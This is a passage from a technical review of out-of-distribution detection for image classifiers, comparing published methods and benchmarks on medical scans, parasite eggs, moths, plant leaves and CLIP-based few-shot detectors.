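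Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this pattern to MDSEns's use of early layers, which respond to colours, edges and simple shapes. Another possible reason is that the covariance is easier to estimate in those layers. The training slides supply about 1,900 cells, while the last layer of the ResNet-50 classifier has 2,048 features, so the cells can't cover every direction in that layer's feature space. The few-shot tests have the same problem, but with a much larger shortfall. Early layers have fewer features, so the same cells can cover every direction.

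Strong results on brain scans with stroke damage, tumours or other changes are also hard to interpret. The stroke scans come from other research groups, and MDSEns perfectly separates scans from a withheld scanner even when the patients belong to the two known classes. Its score of 98.5 on strokes may therefore reflect differences between scanners more than stroke damage.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) has a similar problem with chest X-rays. Its unlisted findings come from an external dataset, so disease and source may change together.

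Results on everyday photographs also show that the best detector on one kind of data can be close to guessing on another. When the classifier is trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and the near-OOD images show other classes, MDSEns averages only 54.5, compared with 72.1 for ViM. Methods based on the classifier's outputs generally do better on these photographs than on medical images. As a possible explanation, Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and usually have fewer classes, which may make the features of known images more compact.

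The perfect score on the withheld scanner suggests a different clinical error. With a threshold that accepted all the known test scans, MDSEns would reject practically every scan from a memory clinic that still used that type of scanner, including those of patients with obvious Alzheimer's disease. That would be sensible if the classifier were inaccurate on these scans, but if it still worked well, the clinic would lose a useful tool because of its equipment.

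Softmax would cause the opposite problem. Gutbrod and colleagues found that when the classifier labels a brain scan "cognitively normal", its outputs are nearly identical for scans with stroke damage and scans from its own dataset. A doctor who relied on the classifier's confidence in that label would get no warning that the scan shows something it wasn't trained on.

### Tuning on one kind of change

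MDSEns also relied on data that a hospital might not have. It uses examples of known and unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. In OpenMIBOOD, the unfamiliar examples come from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, although the individual images differ.

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried this step with only one unfamiliar dataset and found that the learned layer weights changed greatly depending on the dataset. Early layers mattered most for some changes in tumour cells, middle layers for some changes in surgical videos, and later layers for ImageNet photographs. Even two sets of unseen photograph classes led to different weights. A hospital that tuned MDSEns on images from a new scanner might therefore emphasise the wrong layers for detecting a new disease.

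Krumpl and colleagues propose PRISM, which needs no unfamiliar examples. It joins features from early and late layers into one vector and finds the main directions in which known images vary. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. With the same settings throughout, PRISM had the best mean AUROC across benchmarks of everyday, medical and industrial images.

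Multiplying the two quantities gives more weight to images that are unusual in both ways. But an image that is far from every class within the main directions can still get a mild score if it has only a small component outside them. This could happen with an unseen disease that combines familiar visual features in an unfamiliar way.

### Unseen classes from the same dataset

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It defines near-OOD images as those from classes in the same dataset that are missing from training, which matches the definition of OOS. Its far-OOD images come from other medical datasets.

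Their detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an image in five steps and records the model's noise estimates and how they change between steps. It rejects the image if its score is unusual compared with the scores of known images. The table gives the AUROC for the version trained on one large medical dataset and tested on the others without retraining.

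| Dataset | Unseen classes, same dataset | Images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6 | 95.6 |
| Skin lesions | 77.3 | 99.1 |
| Colon tissue | 92.1 | 96.6 |
| Kidney cells | 64.6 | 99.9 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 86.8 | 100 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 89.3 | 70.7 |
| Average | 83.3 | 93.7 |

Unseen classes are harder to detect on five of the six datasets, and the gap is largest for kidney cells. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 83.3 means a threshold that accepts 90% of known images also accepts about 47% of images from unseen classes. For kidney cells, the figure is about 77%.

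Unseen disease is therefore still the harder problem in most of these tests, but detectors no longer always perform close to chance. The comparison with Cao and colleagues is only approximate because the datasets and diseases differ. In datasets with only two classes, such as the pneumonia set, the detector is trained on healthy images and only has to flag abnormal ones. The chest classifier of Cao and colleagues had already been trained on ten abnormal findings, so detecting an abnormality wasn't enough to show that it was unseen.

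The COVID-19 dataset is an exception, because the detector finds the unseen class more easily than it finds images from other datasets. A system that catches unseen diseases may therefore still need a separate check for the wrong kind of image.

Abdi and colleagues also tested how the diffusion model's training data affected detection. On blood cells, a model trained on ImageNet photographs had an AUROC of 59.7, while one trained on colon tissue had 89.6. A model trained on blood cells needed about 10,000 images to approach that result. A laboratory with few images of its own could therefore be better off starting with a model trained on another kind of medical image. Training on a mix of many medical datasets, however, often made detection worse.

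### A few examples of unlisted eye diseases

In *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) use "few-shot" in an unusual sense. It refers to the one to sixteen images of each unlisted disease that they show the network during training. The classifier learns its known classes from 2,343 images, with 312 to 783 per class.

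The images are OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. The classifier sorts them into healthy retinas and three forms of age-related macular degeneration (AMD): early or intermediate AMD, wet AMD (abnormal blood vessels) and geographic atrophy (dying cells). Three diseases outside these classes serve as near-OOD inputs. Diabetic macular oedema and retinal vein occlusion both cause fluid in the retina, as wet AMD often does, and Stargardt disease looks similar to geographic atrophy. The far-OOD inputs are ordinary photographs of the back of the eye.

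Outlier exposure means training a network on examples of unwanted inputs. Araújo and colleagues tried two forms. One trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all known classes, much like the PEELER loss. The other, which worked better, adds a "reject" class for outliers. About half the training batches included outliers, so the same few outlier images recurred many times.

They scored each test image either by its reject-class probability or by cosine distance, which is one minus the image's highest cosine similarity to the centre of any known class. The table shows the AUROC for the three unlisted diseases combined, using the reject-class probability whenever training included outliers.

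| Images shown per unlisted disease | Cosine distance | Reject-class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | – |
| 1 | 88.3 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 91.1 | 93.5 |
| 8 | 93.7 | **96.4** |

Adding eight outlier examples per disease, 24 in all, raises the cosine result by 8.6 points, a relative gain of about 10% according to the paper. Accuracy on the known classes stays about the same. Even without outlier examples, cosine distance does much better than maximum softmax (69.1) and Mahalanobis distance (65.6).

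The reject class is poor at detecting the wrong kind of image. When training included four outliers per disease, the reject-class probability had an AUROC of 67.1 on ordinary eye photographs, compared with 99.2 for cosine distance. The network had learned to recognise three diseases in OCT scans, and an eye photograph resembles none of them. A clinic that used the reject-class probability alone could catch diabetic oedema and still accept an image from the wrong kind of camera. It would be better to use cosine distance, or to check the image type first.

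The examples also help less with unlisted diseases that look different from them. Training with Stargardt scans had very little effect on the AUROC for the two fluid diseases, and training with diabetic oedema scans had little effect on the AUROC for Stargardt disease. The high figures in the table therefore depend on having examples of the diseases the clinic will see.

In this respect, the exposed diseases resemble classes in a few-shot support set, except that they share the label "reject". *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views*, a paper on heart ultrasound videos, makes the same distinction. Its main experiments keep unknown views out of training, and a separate experiment adds them as an outlier class, which the paper describes as turning unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

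The result without outliers, 85.1, is more relevant to a disease that nobody anticipated. More varied outliers might improve on it. Araújo and colleagues cite work on skin diseases in which exposure to many rare conditions also improved the detection of conditions missing from training. Three eye diseases may be too few for a network to learn what unlisted diseases have in common.

Even 85.1 may be somewhat too high. The scans came from several clinical trials and two manufacturers' scanners. Trials usually recruit patients with a particular disease, so scans of the unlisted diseases may differ from scans of the known ones in how the trials recorded them as well as in what they show. The test also includes only 19 scans of Stargardt disease, so the result for that disease is uncertain.

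Araújo and colleagues found that, without outlier exposure, the classifier wrongly labelled most scans of diabetic oedema and vein occlusion as wet AMD, with relatively low uncertainty. Wet AMD was the only training class with fluid, so the network had learned to treat fluid as a sign of it.

The consequences for a patient are hypothetical. Doctors treat all three conditions with similar injections into the eye, so the treatment might still help. But a clinic that accepted the diagnosis of wet AMD might not check a patient with a blocked retinal vein for high blood pressure, a common risk factor. If a patient with Stargardt disease were diagnosed with geographic atrophy, their relatives could miss being told about an inherited condition.

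### Flagging every abnormality or naming the new disease

A clinic could instead train a system on healthy scans only and send anything unusual to a doctor. *Anomaly Detection in Retinal OCT Images With Deep Learning-Based Knowledge Distillation* takes this approach, with a system that also marks the part of the scan that looks abnormal.

Such a system doesn't identify specific diseases, so it won't mistake diabetic oedema for wet AMD, but it also can't show which abnormal scans have a disease that is missing from the classes in the clinic's classifier. Hong and colleagues accordingly treat detecting any disease as a separate task and reserve OOD detection for finding inputs that don't suit an existing classifier.

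Other researchers want a classifier to recognise unseen diseases instead of rejecting them, an alternative that Cao and colleagues also suggested. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which systems had to identify six chest findings, including scoliosis and goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), without any training labels for them. A successful system could name a disease that an ordinary detector would only mark as unknown, but someone must first list that disease as a possible answer.

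The challenge also shows that a reliable test of unseen disease is hard to build. For the external test, the organisers selected 159 X-rays that might show one of the six findings and kept only the 79 in which at least two radiologists confirmed it. Without this step, a test may include images labelled as unseen disease that don't show the disease, and even a perfect detector will then appear to miss cases.

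## Identifying parasite eggs, insects and plant diseases from few examples

A parasitology laboratory may have only five pictures of a rare egg, whereas the medical classifiers had plenty of labelled images of the diseases they were trained to recognise. Surveys of tropical moths can be expected to find undescribed species. In these tasks, known classes have few examples and new classes appear routinely. An expert can label some of the specimens the classifier rejects, which turns an unknown class into a known one.

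### Parasite eggs and the distances between classes

Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection*, worked with microscope images of 20 types of parasite egg. They treated 15 types as known, with 5 to 20 labelled eggs each, and held out the other five. Their system finds the eggs in an image using a detector called DETR, then labels or rejects each egg by its distance to the nearest prototype, as MinDist does.

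Their addition concerns where the prototypes lie relative to each other. Ordinary training pulls each egg towards its own prototype and away from the rest, but takes no account of which types look alike. Rao and colleagues measure the dissimilarity $D_{ij}$ of two types as the average squared pixel difference between their labelled eggs. They also measure the distance $G_{ij}$ between the two prototypes. After rescaling both sets of numbers to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they add this term to the training objective, where $E$ is the set of all pairs of known types:

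$$L_{\text{CG}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\big(\hat G_{ij}-\hat D_{ij}\big)^2$$

Because of the rescaling, the sum simplifies to $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of distances. Doubling every distance between prototypes, or adding the same amount to each, therefore doesn't change the sum. The term influences how the known types are arranged, but it doesn't directly control how tightly each type clusters or how far an unknown egg lies from the nearest prototype, so it can help rejection only indirectly.

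The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed eggs, badly placed boxes and wrong labels. The baseline is the same system without the class-geometry term.

| Test | Baseline | With class geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types, 5 examples each | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Known types, 10 examples each | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| Known types and an "unknown" category | 0.045 | 0.061 |
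| Five new types, only their own prototypes | 0.063 | 0.156 |
| Five new types, all 20 prototypes | 0.057 | 0.135 |
| Original 15 types, all 20 prototypes | 0.057 | 0.067 |

All the scores are too low for a laboratory to rely on this system yet. The third row is also weak evidence that class geometry helps to reject unknown eggs, because its score combines results for known and unknown eggs. If that score gives all 16 categories equal weight, the result for unknown eggs would have to improve by about 0.26 to account for the whole increase of 0.016. Most of the increase probably comes from better results on known eggs.

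Rao and colleagues do score unknown objects separately on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, though with far more training data. When they retrained the whole detector with the class-geometry term, it still found 7.5% of unknown objects in the first stage of the test, but the share it found in the next two stages rose from about 6% to between 8% and 10%.

The egg images and the baseline come from *FSP-DETR* (Trehan, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), which reports separate results for unknown eggs. The method rejects an egg if it is closest to an "unknown" prototype, which is the average of the known and background prototypes and so resembles the generic point of Centered GROOS. Recall was 0.74 on unknown eggs and 0.24 on known ones, but the mAP for unknown eggs was 0.02. Dividing 0.02 by 0.74 suggests that roughly 3% of the boxes labelled "unknown" contained an unknown egg.

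These figures conflict with the later paper, where the same baseline has a recall of 0.141 on known and unknown eggs together. Any average of 0.24 and 0.74 would be higher than that, so the two teams must have run or scored the test differently. Trehan and colleagues also contradict themselves about the unknown prototype. They say they built it without any examples of the held-out types, but elsewhere say those five types formed a single "new class" prototype during training.

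Rao and colleagues chose their rejection threshold using validation images but don't specify whether these included unknown types. If the images did include them, the threshold was chosen with information that a laboratory facing a new parasite wouldn't have.

All 3,001 eggs came from one diagnostic laboratory, which photographed them with one model of microscope, so the tests include no deliberate change of equipment. But the eggs came from various host animals, so the debris around an egg may differ between types and make some unknown types easier to spot.

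### Adding a rejected class to the support set

Once an expert has identified a few eggs of a new type, the system computes a prototype from them. The existing prototypes do not change, and nobody has to retrain the encoder.

The last three rows of the table show the results after all five held-out types were added in this way. Class geometry more than doubles the score on the new types. The original types score slightly lower because they now compete with five more prototypes. If this test also used five examples per type, the original types' score fell by about 0.009 with or without class geometry.

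The large gain on new types doesn't seem to depend on which eggs look alike. Rao and colleagues repeated the test after shuffling the dissimilarities among the pairs of types. The score on new types with only their own prototypes was 0.166, slightly higher than the 0.156 with the real dissimilarities. They suggest that even arbitrary spacing helps separate new prototypes. Perhaps matching any detailed pattern of distances forces the encoder to use more of its feature space, which leaves room for new types. With five examples per known type, random dissimilarities also gave about half of the improvement on known eggs.

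Adding a class can also introduce errors, as the four species on a line show. Suppose the user labels some specimens of class 2 and keeps the threshold at 2. The classifier now labels 95% of that species correctly, but it also gives the label 2 to 2.3% of class −2, specimens it used to reject. It gives the same label to 2.3% of the still unknown class 6, a species it used to reject almost entirely. Each new prototype enlarges the region in which the classifier accepts specimens, so a threshold that suited two classes may be too loose for twenty.

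The egg test also makes the first step easier than it would be in practice, because the examples of each new type come from the labelled dataset. A laboratory would find its examples among the eggs that the system rejected, and these may not be typical. For example, a new species might be centred at −0.5 on the line, close to class −2. The classifier rejects only readings above 0, which are about 31% of the species, and the rejected readings average 0.64. With a prototype at 0.64, the classifier would label 43% of the new species as class −2, compared with 23% if the prototype were at the species' true centre. An expert could reduce this bias by also checking some accepted specimens.

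### A learned threshold for moths

In *Few-Shot Learning with Novelty Detection*, Bjerge, Bodesheim and Karstoft (2024) tested a Prototypical Network on 200 species of European moth, with about eleven photographs of each. They trained it on 100 species, set the threshold on another 50 and tested it on the remaining 50. At test time, the network compares each query with the prototypes by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity has a fixed range from −1 to 1, which they expected to make a threshold easier to learn.

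To find the threshold, they run episodes on the validation species with no unknown queries. Each correctly labelled query provides one "known" similarity, to its own prototype, and several "outlier" similarities, to the prototypes of the other species. They fit a normal distribution to each group and weight the two by the expected numbers of known species $K$ and novel species $M$. The threshold $t$ is where the weighted curves cross. If both groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $\mu_k$ and $\mu_o$, this gives

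$$t = \frac{\mu_k+\mu_o}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_k-\mu_o}\,\ln\frac{M}{K}$$

The method therefore needs no examples of the species it must reject, but it does need the ratio $M/K$, which the researchers knew because they designed the test. They acknowledge that the ratio would be hard to estimate in practice and suggest starting with equal numbers.

Each outlier similarity also compares a query with only one wrong prototype, whereas the classifier will later accept a novel moth if it is similar enough to any of the $K$ prototypes. If a novel moth had an independent 5% chance of matching each prototype, the classifier would accept 23% of novel moths with five prototypes and 87% with forty.

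The results show the same tendency. Each test had one novel species. The shares of known moths rejected are calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming every species had the same number of queries.

| Known species | Novel rejected, 5 examples | Known rejected, 5 examples | Novel rejected, 1 example | Known rejected, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.6% | 1.9% | 94.7% | 24% |
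| 10 | 61.7% | 1.5% | 87.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 44.1% | 1.2% | 82.2% | 19% |
| 40 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 75.9% | 17% |

With five examples per species and forty known species, the classifier accepts more than two-thirds of novel moths as known species. This is partly because the formula lowers the threshold when novel species are a smaller share of the total. The classifier then also rejects fewer known moths, so rejecting fewer novel moths doesn't necessarily mean it has become worse at ranking them against known ones.

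With one example per species, the threshold is too strict and the classifier rejects about a fifth of known moths, probably because Bjerge and colleagues used five examples per species in all their validation episodes. A query usually resembles one photograph less closely than the average of five. By the variance calculation used earlier for calibration, its expected squared distance from the prototype rises from $1.2v$ with five examples to $2v$ with one. A user with a different number of examples should therefore relearn the threshold.

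Bjerge and colleagues also changed the training objective. Their scatter loss is

$$J_s = \frac{\sigma_k+\sigma_o}{|\mu_k-\mu_o|}$$

calculated from distances during training. It is small when the known and outlier groups are each compact and lie far apart. They can combine it with the usual classification loss or use it alone. Used alone, it still teaches the network to classify, because only correctly labelled queries count towards the averages.

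On Omniglot, with 30 known characters and five examples each, replacing the classification loss with the scatter loss raised the F1 score for novel characters from 0.64 to 0.83. The scatter loss alone also worked best on the moths, but on miniImageNet it worked best in a mixture, with a weight of only 10%.

Training on related species greatly improved the detection of novel moths. An encoder trained only on ImageNet found 25% of them, and 39% of its rejections were correct. After further training on the 100 moth species, with equal weight on the two losses, these figures rose to 80% and 84%. A biologist who studies a group with no such collection of relatives should expect results closer to those of the ImageNet-only encoder.

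The support and query images came at random from the same few photographs of each species, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would work if the labelled moths came from a museum and the queries from a light trap, or if the two sets came from different seasons.

### Local moths, Australian moths and other insects

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 detectors on three kinds of unknown input. The first is local moths, which are species from the same region or just outside it that the classifier hasn't learned. The second is non-local moths, which are Australian species that stand in for invasive species. The third is other insects and some arachnids. The classifiers aren't few-shot, since they learned from an average of about 350 images per species in north-eastern North America and 114 in Central America.

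The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The Energy method used thousands of other moth species as examples of unknowns during training, and RotPred trained the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated.

| Detector | N.E. America: local | Australian | Non-moths | Central America: local | Australian | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 86.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
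| Mahalanobis | 73.6 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| RotPred | 77.6 | 85.7 | 95.9 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| MDSEns | 53.2 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 91.2 |

Every detector in the table does worst on local moths, which are more often close relatives of the known species and so tend to look like them. In North America, Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax detect non-moths equally well, but Mahalanobis is 13 points worse on local moths. Someone who chose a detector by testing it on beetles and spiders could easily pick one that misses new moths.

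MDSEns, which had the best near-OOD averages in the medical tests, is barely better than guessing on local moths. Chen and colleagues took the known and unknown images for the moth tests from the same public database, GBIF, to keep covariate shift small. The poor result supports the suspicion that MDSEns did well on medical images mainly by detecting changes in equipment.

The choice of practice unknowns also matters. Training the Energy method for Central America with everyday photographs instead of moths as practice unknowns lowered its AUROC from 90.1 to 85.3 on local moths but raised it from 91.3 to 93.9 on non-moths. Practice unknowns seemed to have a similar effect in chatbot training.

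*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each known species its own "unknown" option. It trains that option on practice species that resemble the known one, so the method judges a doubtful moth against its lookalikes. In Central America, the method scored 95.8 on local moths, 98.7 on Australian moths and 99.1 on non-moths. Much of the improvement comes from a newer encoder, since an ordinary classifier with that encoder and no practice species already scored 92.9 on local moths.

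A version that also uses each photograph's location raised the score on Australian moths to 99.7. This gain may not carry over to real invaders. Photographs taken in Australia are easy to recognise from their coordinates, but an Australian moth that had reached Panama would have Panamanian coordinates.

Chen and colleagues also collected 197 images of 133 species outside the known set on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Dozens of these species are probably new to science. Detectors that did well on the local moths generally did well here too, using a threshold that rejected 5% of known moths and could be set without the unknown species in this test. However, the Panama images come from a different source than the images of known species, so a detector may have responded partly to the style of photography.

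If new species were rare, most flagged specimens would belong to known species, as with HyperMix. In the Central American test set, 5% of the known moths is about 908 images, compared with 197 from Panama.

When Chen and colleagues hid the moths and left the backgrounds, the AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 80 to 47, so the detector was not relying on backgrounds. The benchmark doesn't include the lower-resolution camera-trap images that a monitoring station would produce, so it doesn't test whether its detectors would reject known moths photographed by a trap.

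### Diseased leaves and two kinds of knowledge

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, used healthy leaves of 12 plants as the known classes and 26 classes of diseased leaf from the same dataset, PlantVillage, as the unknowns. The classifier was trained on 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per plant, or on all available images, about 1,000 per plant on average.

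An encoder fine-tuned on a few healthy leaves may lose general visual knowledge that would help it notice a disease. Dong and colleagues therefore keep a copy of the original encoder and average three scores. One comes from the classifier's outputs. The other two measure the query's similarity to its closest training image, one using the fine-tuned encoder's features and the other using the original's. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, they use only the two similarity scores.

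The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for each number of examples per class. The cotton rows come from a separate test on photographs taken in fields.

| Data and encoder | Score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage, vision transformer | Classifier outputs | 78.3 | 83.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| PlantVillage, vision transformer | Ensemble | 93.1 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
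| PlantVillage, CLIP | Image-text match | 72.0 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 87.8 | 96.5 |
| PlantVillage, CLIP | Ensemble | 93.8 | 96.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Cotton, vision transformer | Classifier outputs | 77.0 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 95.5 |
| Cotton, vision transformer | Ensemble | 79.1 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 | 97.6 |

The ensemble helps most when examples are scarce. With two images per plant and a threshold that accepts 95% of healthy leaves, the vision transformer accepts 72% of diseased leaves using the classifier's outputs and 34% using the ensemble.

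A good result may not require adapting the encoder. In two of the CLIP tests, fine-tuning changed the text prompts but not the image encoder, so both similarity scores were the same. The "ensemble" therefore just compared each leaf with its nearest labelled image in CLIP's original features. This gave an AUROC of 91.6 with 24 labelled images. CoCoOp, the better of the two prompt-tuning methods, reached 88.6 with its usual score after training on the whole dataset.

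CoCoOp also made a mistake that could harm a crop. After training on 16 images per plant, it labelled more than 90% of diseased peach leaves as healthy peach, with high confidence. It had learned to recognise the plant, which did little to help it detect the disease. It was much less confident about diseased orange leaves, because the known classes did not include healthy orange leaves.

Results on cotton are much worse. With 16 examples per class, the ensemble still accepts 51% of images of unknown problems at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. Dong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complex field scenes and warn that the method may need improvement before farmers can depend on it. But the task is also harder, because the known cotton classes include two diseases and aphid damage, so the ensemble can no longer reject a leaf just because it looks unhealthy. The comparison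 doesn't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the harder classes.

The ensemble gives its scores equal weight, so the researchers had no weights to tune on unknown diseases. But as in the HyperMix tests, they needed the test labels to find the threshold that accepts 95% of known leaves. The method also rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 over all the samples, so one image with an extreme score can change how much that score counts for the rest.

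None of these tests deliberately changes the camera or season between the labelled images and the queries. But in a further test on strawberries, the healthy leaves came from PlantVillage and the diseased plants from another collection, so a detector could partly separate the healthy leaves from the unknown diseases by the style of the photographs.

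## Image-text models adapted with a few examples

Most few-shot encoders learn from images that people have sorted into classes. CLIP, which Dong and colleagues tried on plant leaves, learned from web images and their accompanying text. It can classify photographs given only the class names, so it may already have learned a class that is missing from the support set.

### Classifying by name

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce features of the same length. To sort a photograph into one of $C$ classes, a developer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a pug" and encodes it as $t_c$. The photograph's features $z$ and the text features all have length one, so their dot product is the cosine similarity:

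$$s_c = z\cdot t_c, \qquad P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_c/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

CLIP's own temperature $T$ is 0.01. The phrases take the place of prototypes, but the softmax still leaves no probability for "none of these".

Suppose a photograph of a Labrador has a similarity of 0.27 to the phrase for Newfoundlands and 0.22 to the phrase for pugs. With only those two names, CLIP gives "Newfoundland" a probability of 0.993. If the user adds the name "Labrador" and its similarity is 0.30, "Newfoundland" drops to 0.05 and "Labrador" gets 0.95. The user can then reject the photograph without having labelled any photographs of Labradors.

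When the missing names are unavailable, a common score is maximum concept matching (MCM), the highest softmax probability at $T=1$. Similarities usually differ by a few tenths at most, so at this temperature

$$\log \text{MCM} \approx \max_c s_c - \bar s - \log C$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over all the names. MCM thus measures how far the best-matching name stands out from the average one. A variant, GL-MCM, adds the best match found in any small patch of the image.

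Labelled images can improve on this in several ways. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from the labelled images, leaving both encoders unchanged. LoCoOp also divides each training photograph into patches. If the true class isn't among a patch's best matches, LoCoOp treats the patch as background and uses it as an example of an unknown input, training the prompts to give it equal probabilities for all classes. Tip-Adapter needs no training. It stores the features of the labelled images in a cache and adjusts the class scores using a query's similarity to them.

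### What "few-shot OOD detection" tests here

With image-text models, "few-shot" refers only to the number of examples per class. The most common test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. Sixteen examples per class therefore make 16,000 labelled images, compared with 25 in a 5-way 5-shot episode. The known classes also stay the same throughout the test. The unknown inputs come from four other datasets: iNaturalist (wild species), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures.

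*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) and *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) rely on this test. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds unknown classes that are closer to the known ones. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025), which isn't a few-shot study, holds out classes from the same dataset and alters the images of known classes.

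| Known classes | Test inputs | New classes? | Changed source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 100 ImageNet classes | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Far-OOD: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD: SSB-hard, NINCO, ImageNet-O | Yes | Little |
| ImageNet classes | ImageNet-1k-OOD: other classes from the larger ImageNet-21k | Yes | No |
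| 23 textures, or 19 land types in satellite images | The remaining classes of the same dataset | Yes | No |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | The same classes with corruptions or in other styles | No | Yes |

Only ImageNet-1k-OOD and the held-out textures and land types closely match the definition of OOS. The detector should accept the images in the last row. The entry for near-OOD is "little" because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues define near-OOD data as changing only the classes, though separately assembled collections may still differ somewhat in style.

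### Prompts for known and unknown classes

The adaptive multi-prompt contrastive network (AMCN) of Fang and colleagues gives CLIP some unknown classes to choose from. It uses three kinds of prompt:

$$[W_1]\cdots[W_N][\text{known name}] \qquad [M_1]\cdots[M_N][\text{borrowed name}] \qquad [H_1]\cdots[H_N][\text{learned name}]$$

The letters stand for learned vectors. A borrowed name comes from another dataset and isn't among the known classes. A learned name starts as a borrowed one, but training can change it into something that no word describes. AMCN uses 50 prompts with borrowed names and 50 with learned names.

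Let $z$ be the features of a training image, $k$ those of its class's prompt and $U$ the set of unknown prompts. With $A(a,b)=\exp(\cos(a,b)/\sigma)$ and a weight $w$, the main training term is essentially

$$-\log\frac{w\,A(z,k)}{w\,A(z,k)+(1-w)\sum_{u\in U}A(z,u)}$$

This term rewards a closer match to the image's own class than to the unknown prompts. Another term uses the average $\bar u$ of the unknown prompts:

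$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert z-k\rVert-\lVert z-\bar u\rVert\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the image is closer to its own class than to $\bar u$. GROOS imposes the same condition on known queries, with its generic point in place of $\bar u$. But all of AMCN's training images belong to known classes, so the penalty cannot train it to place images of unknown classes correctly.

AMCN also sets a separate threshold for each class, because some classes vary more than others. It takes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the scores of the class's labelled images and combines them:

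$$P_c=\lambda\mu_c+(1-\lambda)\sigma_c$$

A query counts as unknown if it fails the test for every class. The printed test accepts scores below the threshold, which is probably a mistake, because higher scores mean better matches and the paper's formula for updating its estimate of unknown inputs treats low scores as a sign that an input is unknown. With one labelled image per class, the formula for $\sigma_c$ gives 0/0, so the one-shot results must use some other value.

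Without the prompts that use the borrowed names, AMCN's AUROC on Textures with eight examples per class fell from 93.4 to 88.4. It is unclear how closely those names matched the test classes, because Fang and colleagues describe the unknown test data as inaccessible during training but use the same symbol for those data and for the source of the names. If some names described the test images, part of the result would come from having information about the test data in advance.

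### One-class Gaussian processes on frozen features

GP-Adapter leaves CLIP and its prompts unchanged. For each class, it fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The target value is 1 for every labelled image of the class, and there are no negative examples. Similarity between images follows the kernel

$$g(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

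Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities among the class's $K$ labelled images and $g_z$ the list of their similarities to the query. Leaving out a tiny noise term, the predicted mean and variance are

$$\mu_c(z)=g_z^\top G^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad v_c(z)=a_c\big(1-g_z^\top G^{-1}g_z\big)$$

where $a_c$ sets the scale of the variance. At a labelled image, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. Far from all of them, the mean approaches 0 and the variance approaches $a_c$.

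A second Gaussian process does the same for the class name, using seven phrasings of it and the dot product as the kernel. GP-Adapter then combines the two with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.15 on the images:

$$\mu_c=\alpha\mu_c^{\text{img}}+(1-\alpha)\mu_c^{\text{text}}, \qquad v_c=\alpha^2v_c^{\text{img}}+(1-\alpha)^2v_c^{\text{text}}$$

The final score multiplies the highest softmax probability by a factor that depends on how much the variances differ between classes:

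$$s(z)=\max_c \frac{e^{\mu_c}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j}}\left(1+\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}\right)$$

A known query should be near the examples of one class and far from those of most others, so its variances should differ widely between classes. A foreign query should be far from the examples of every class, so its variances should be similar.

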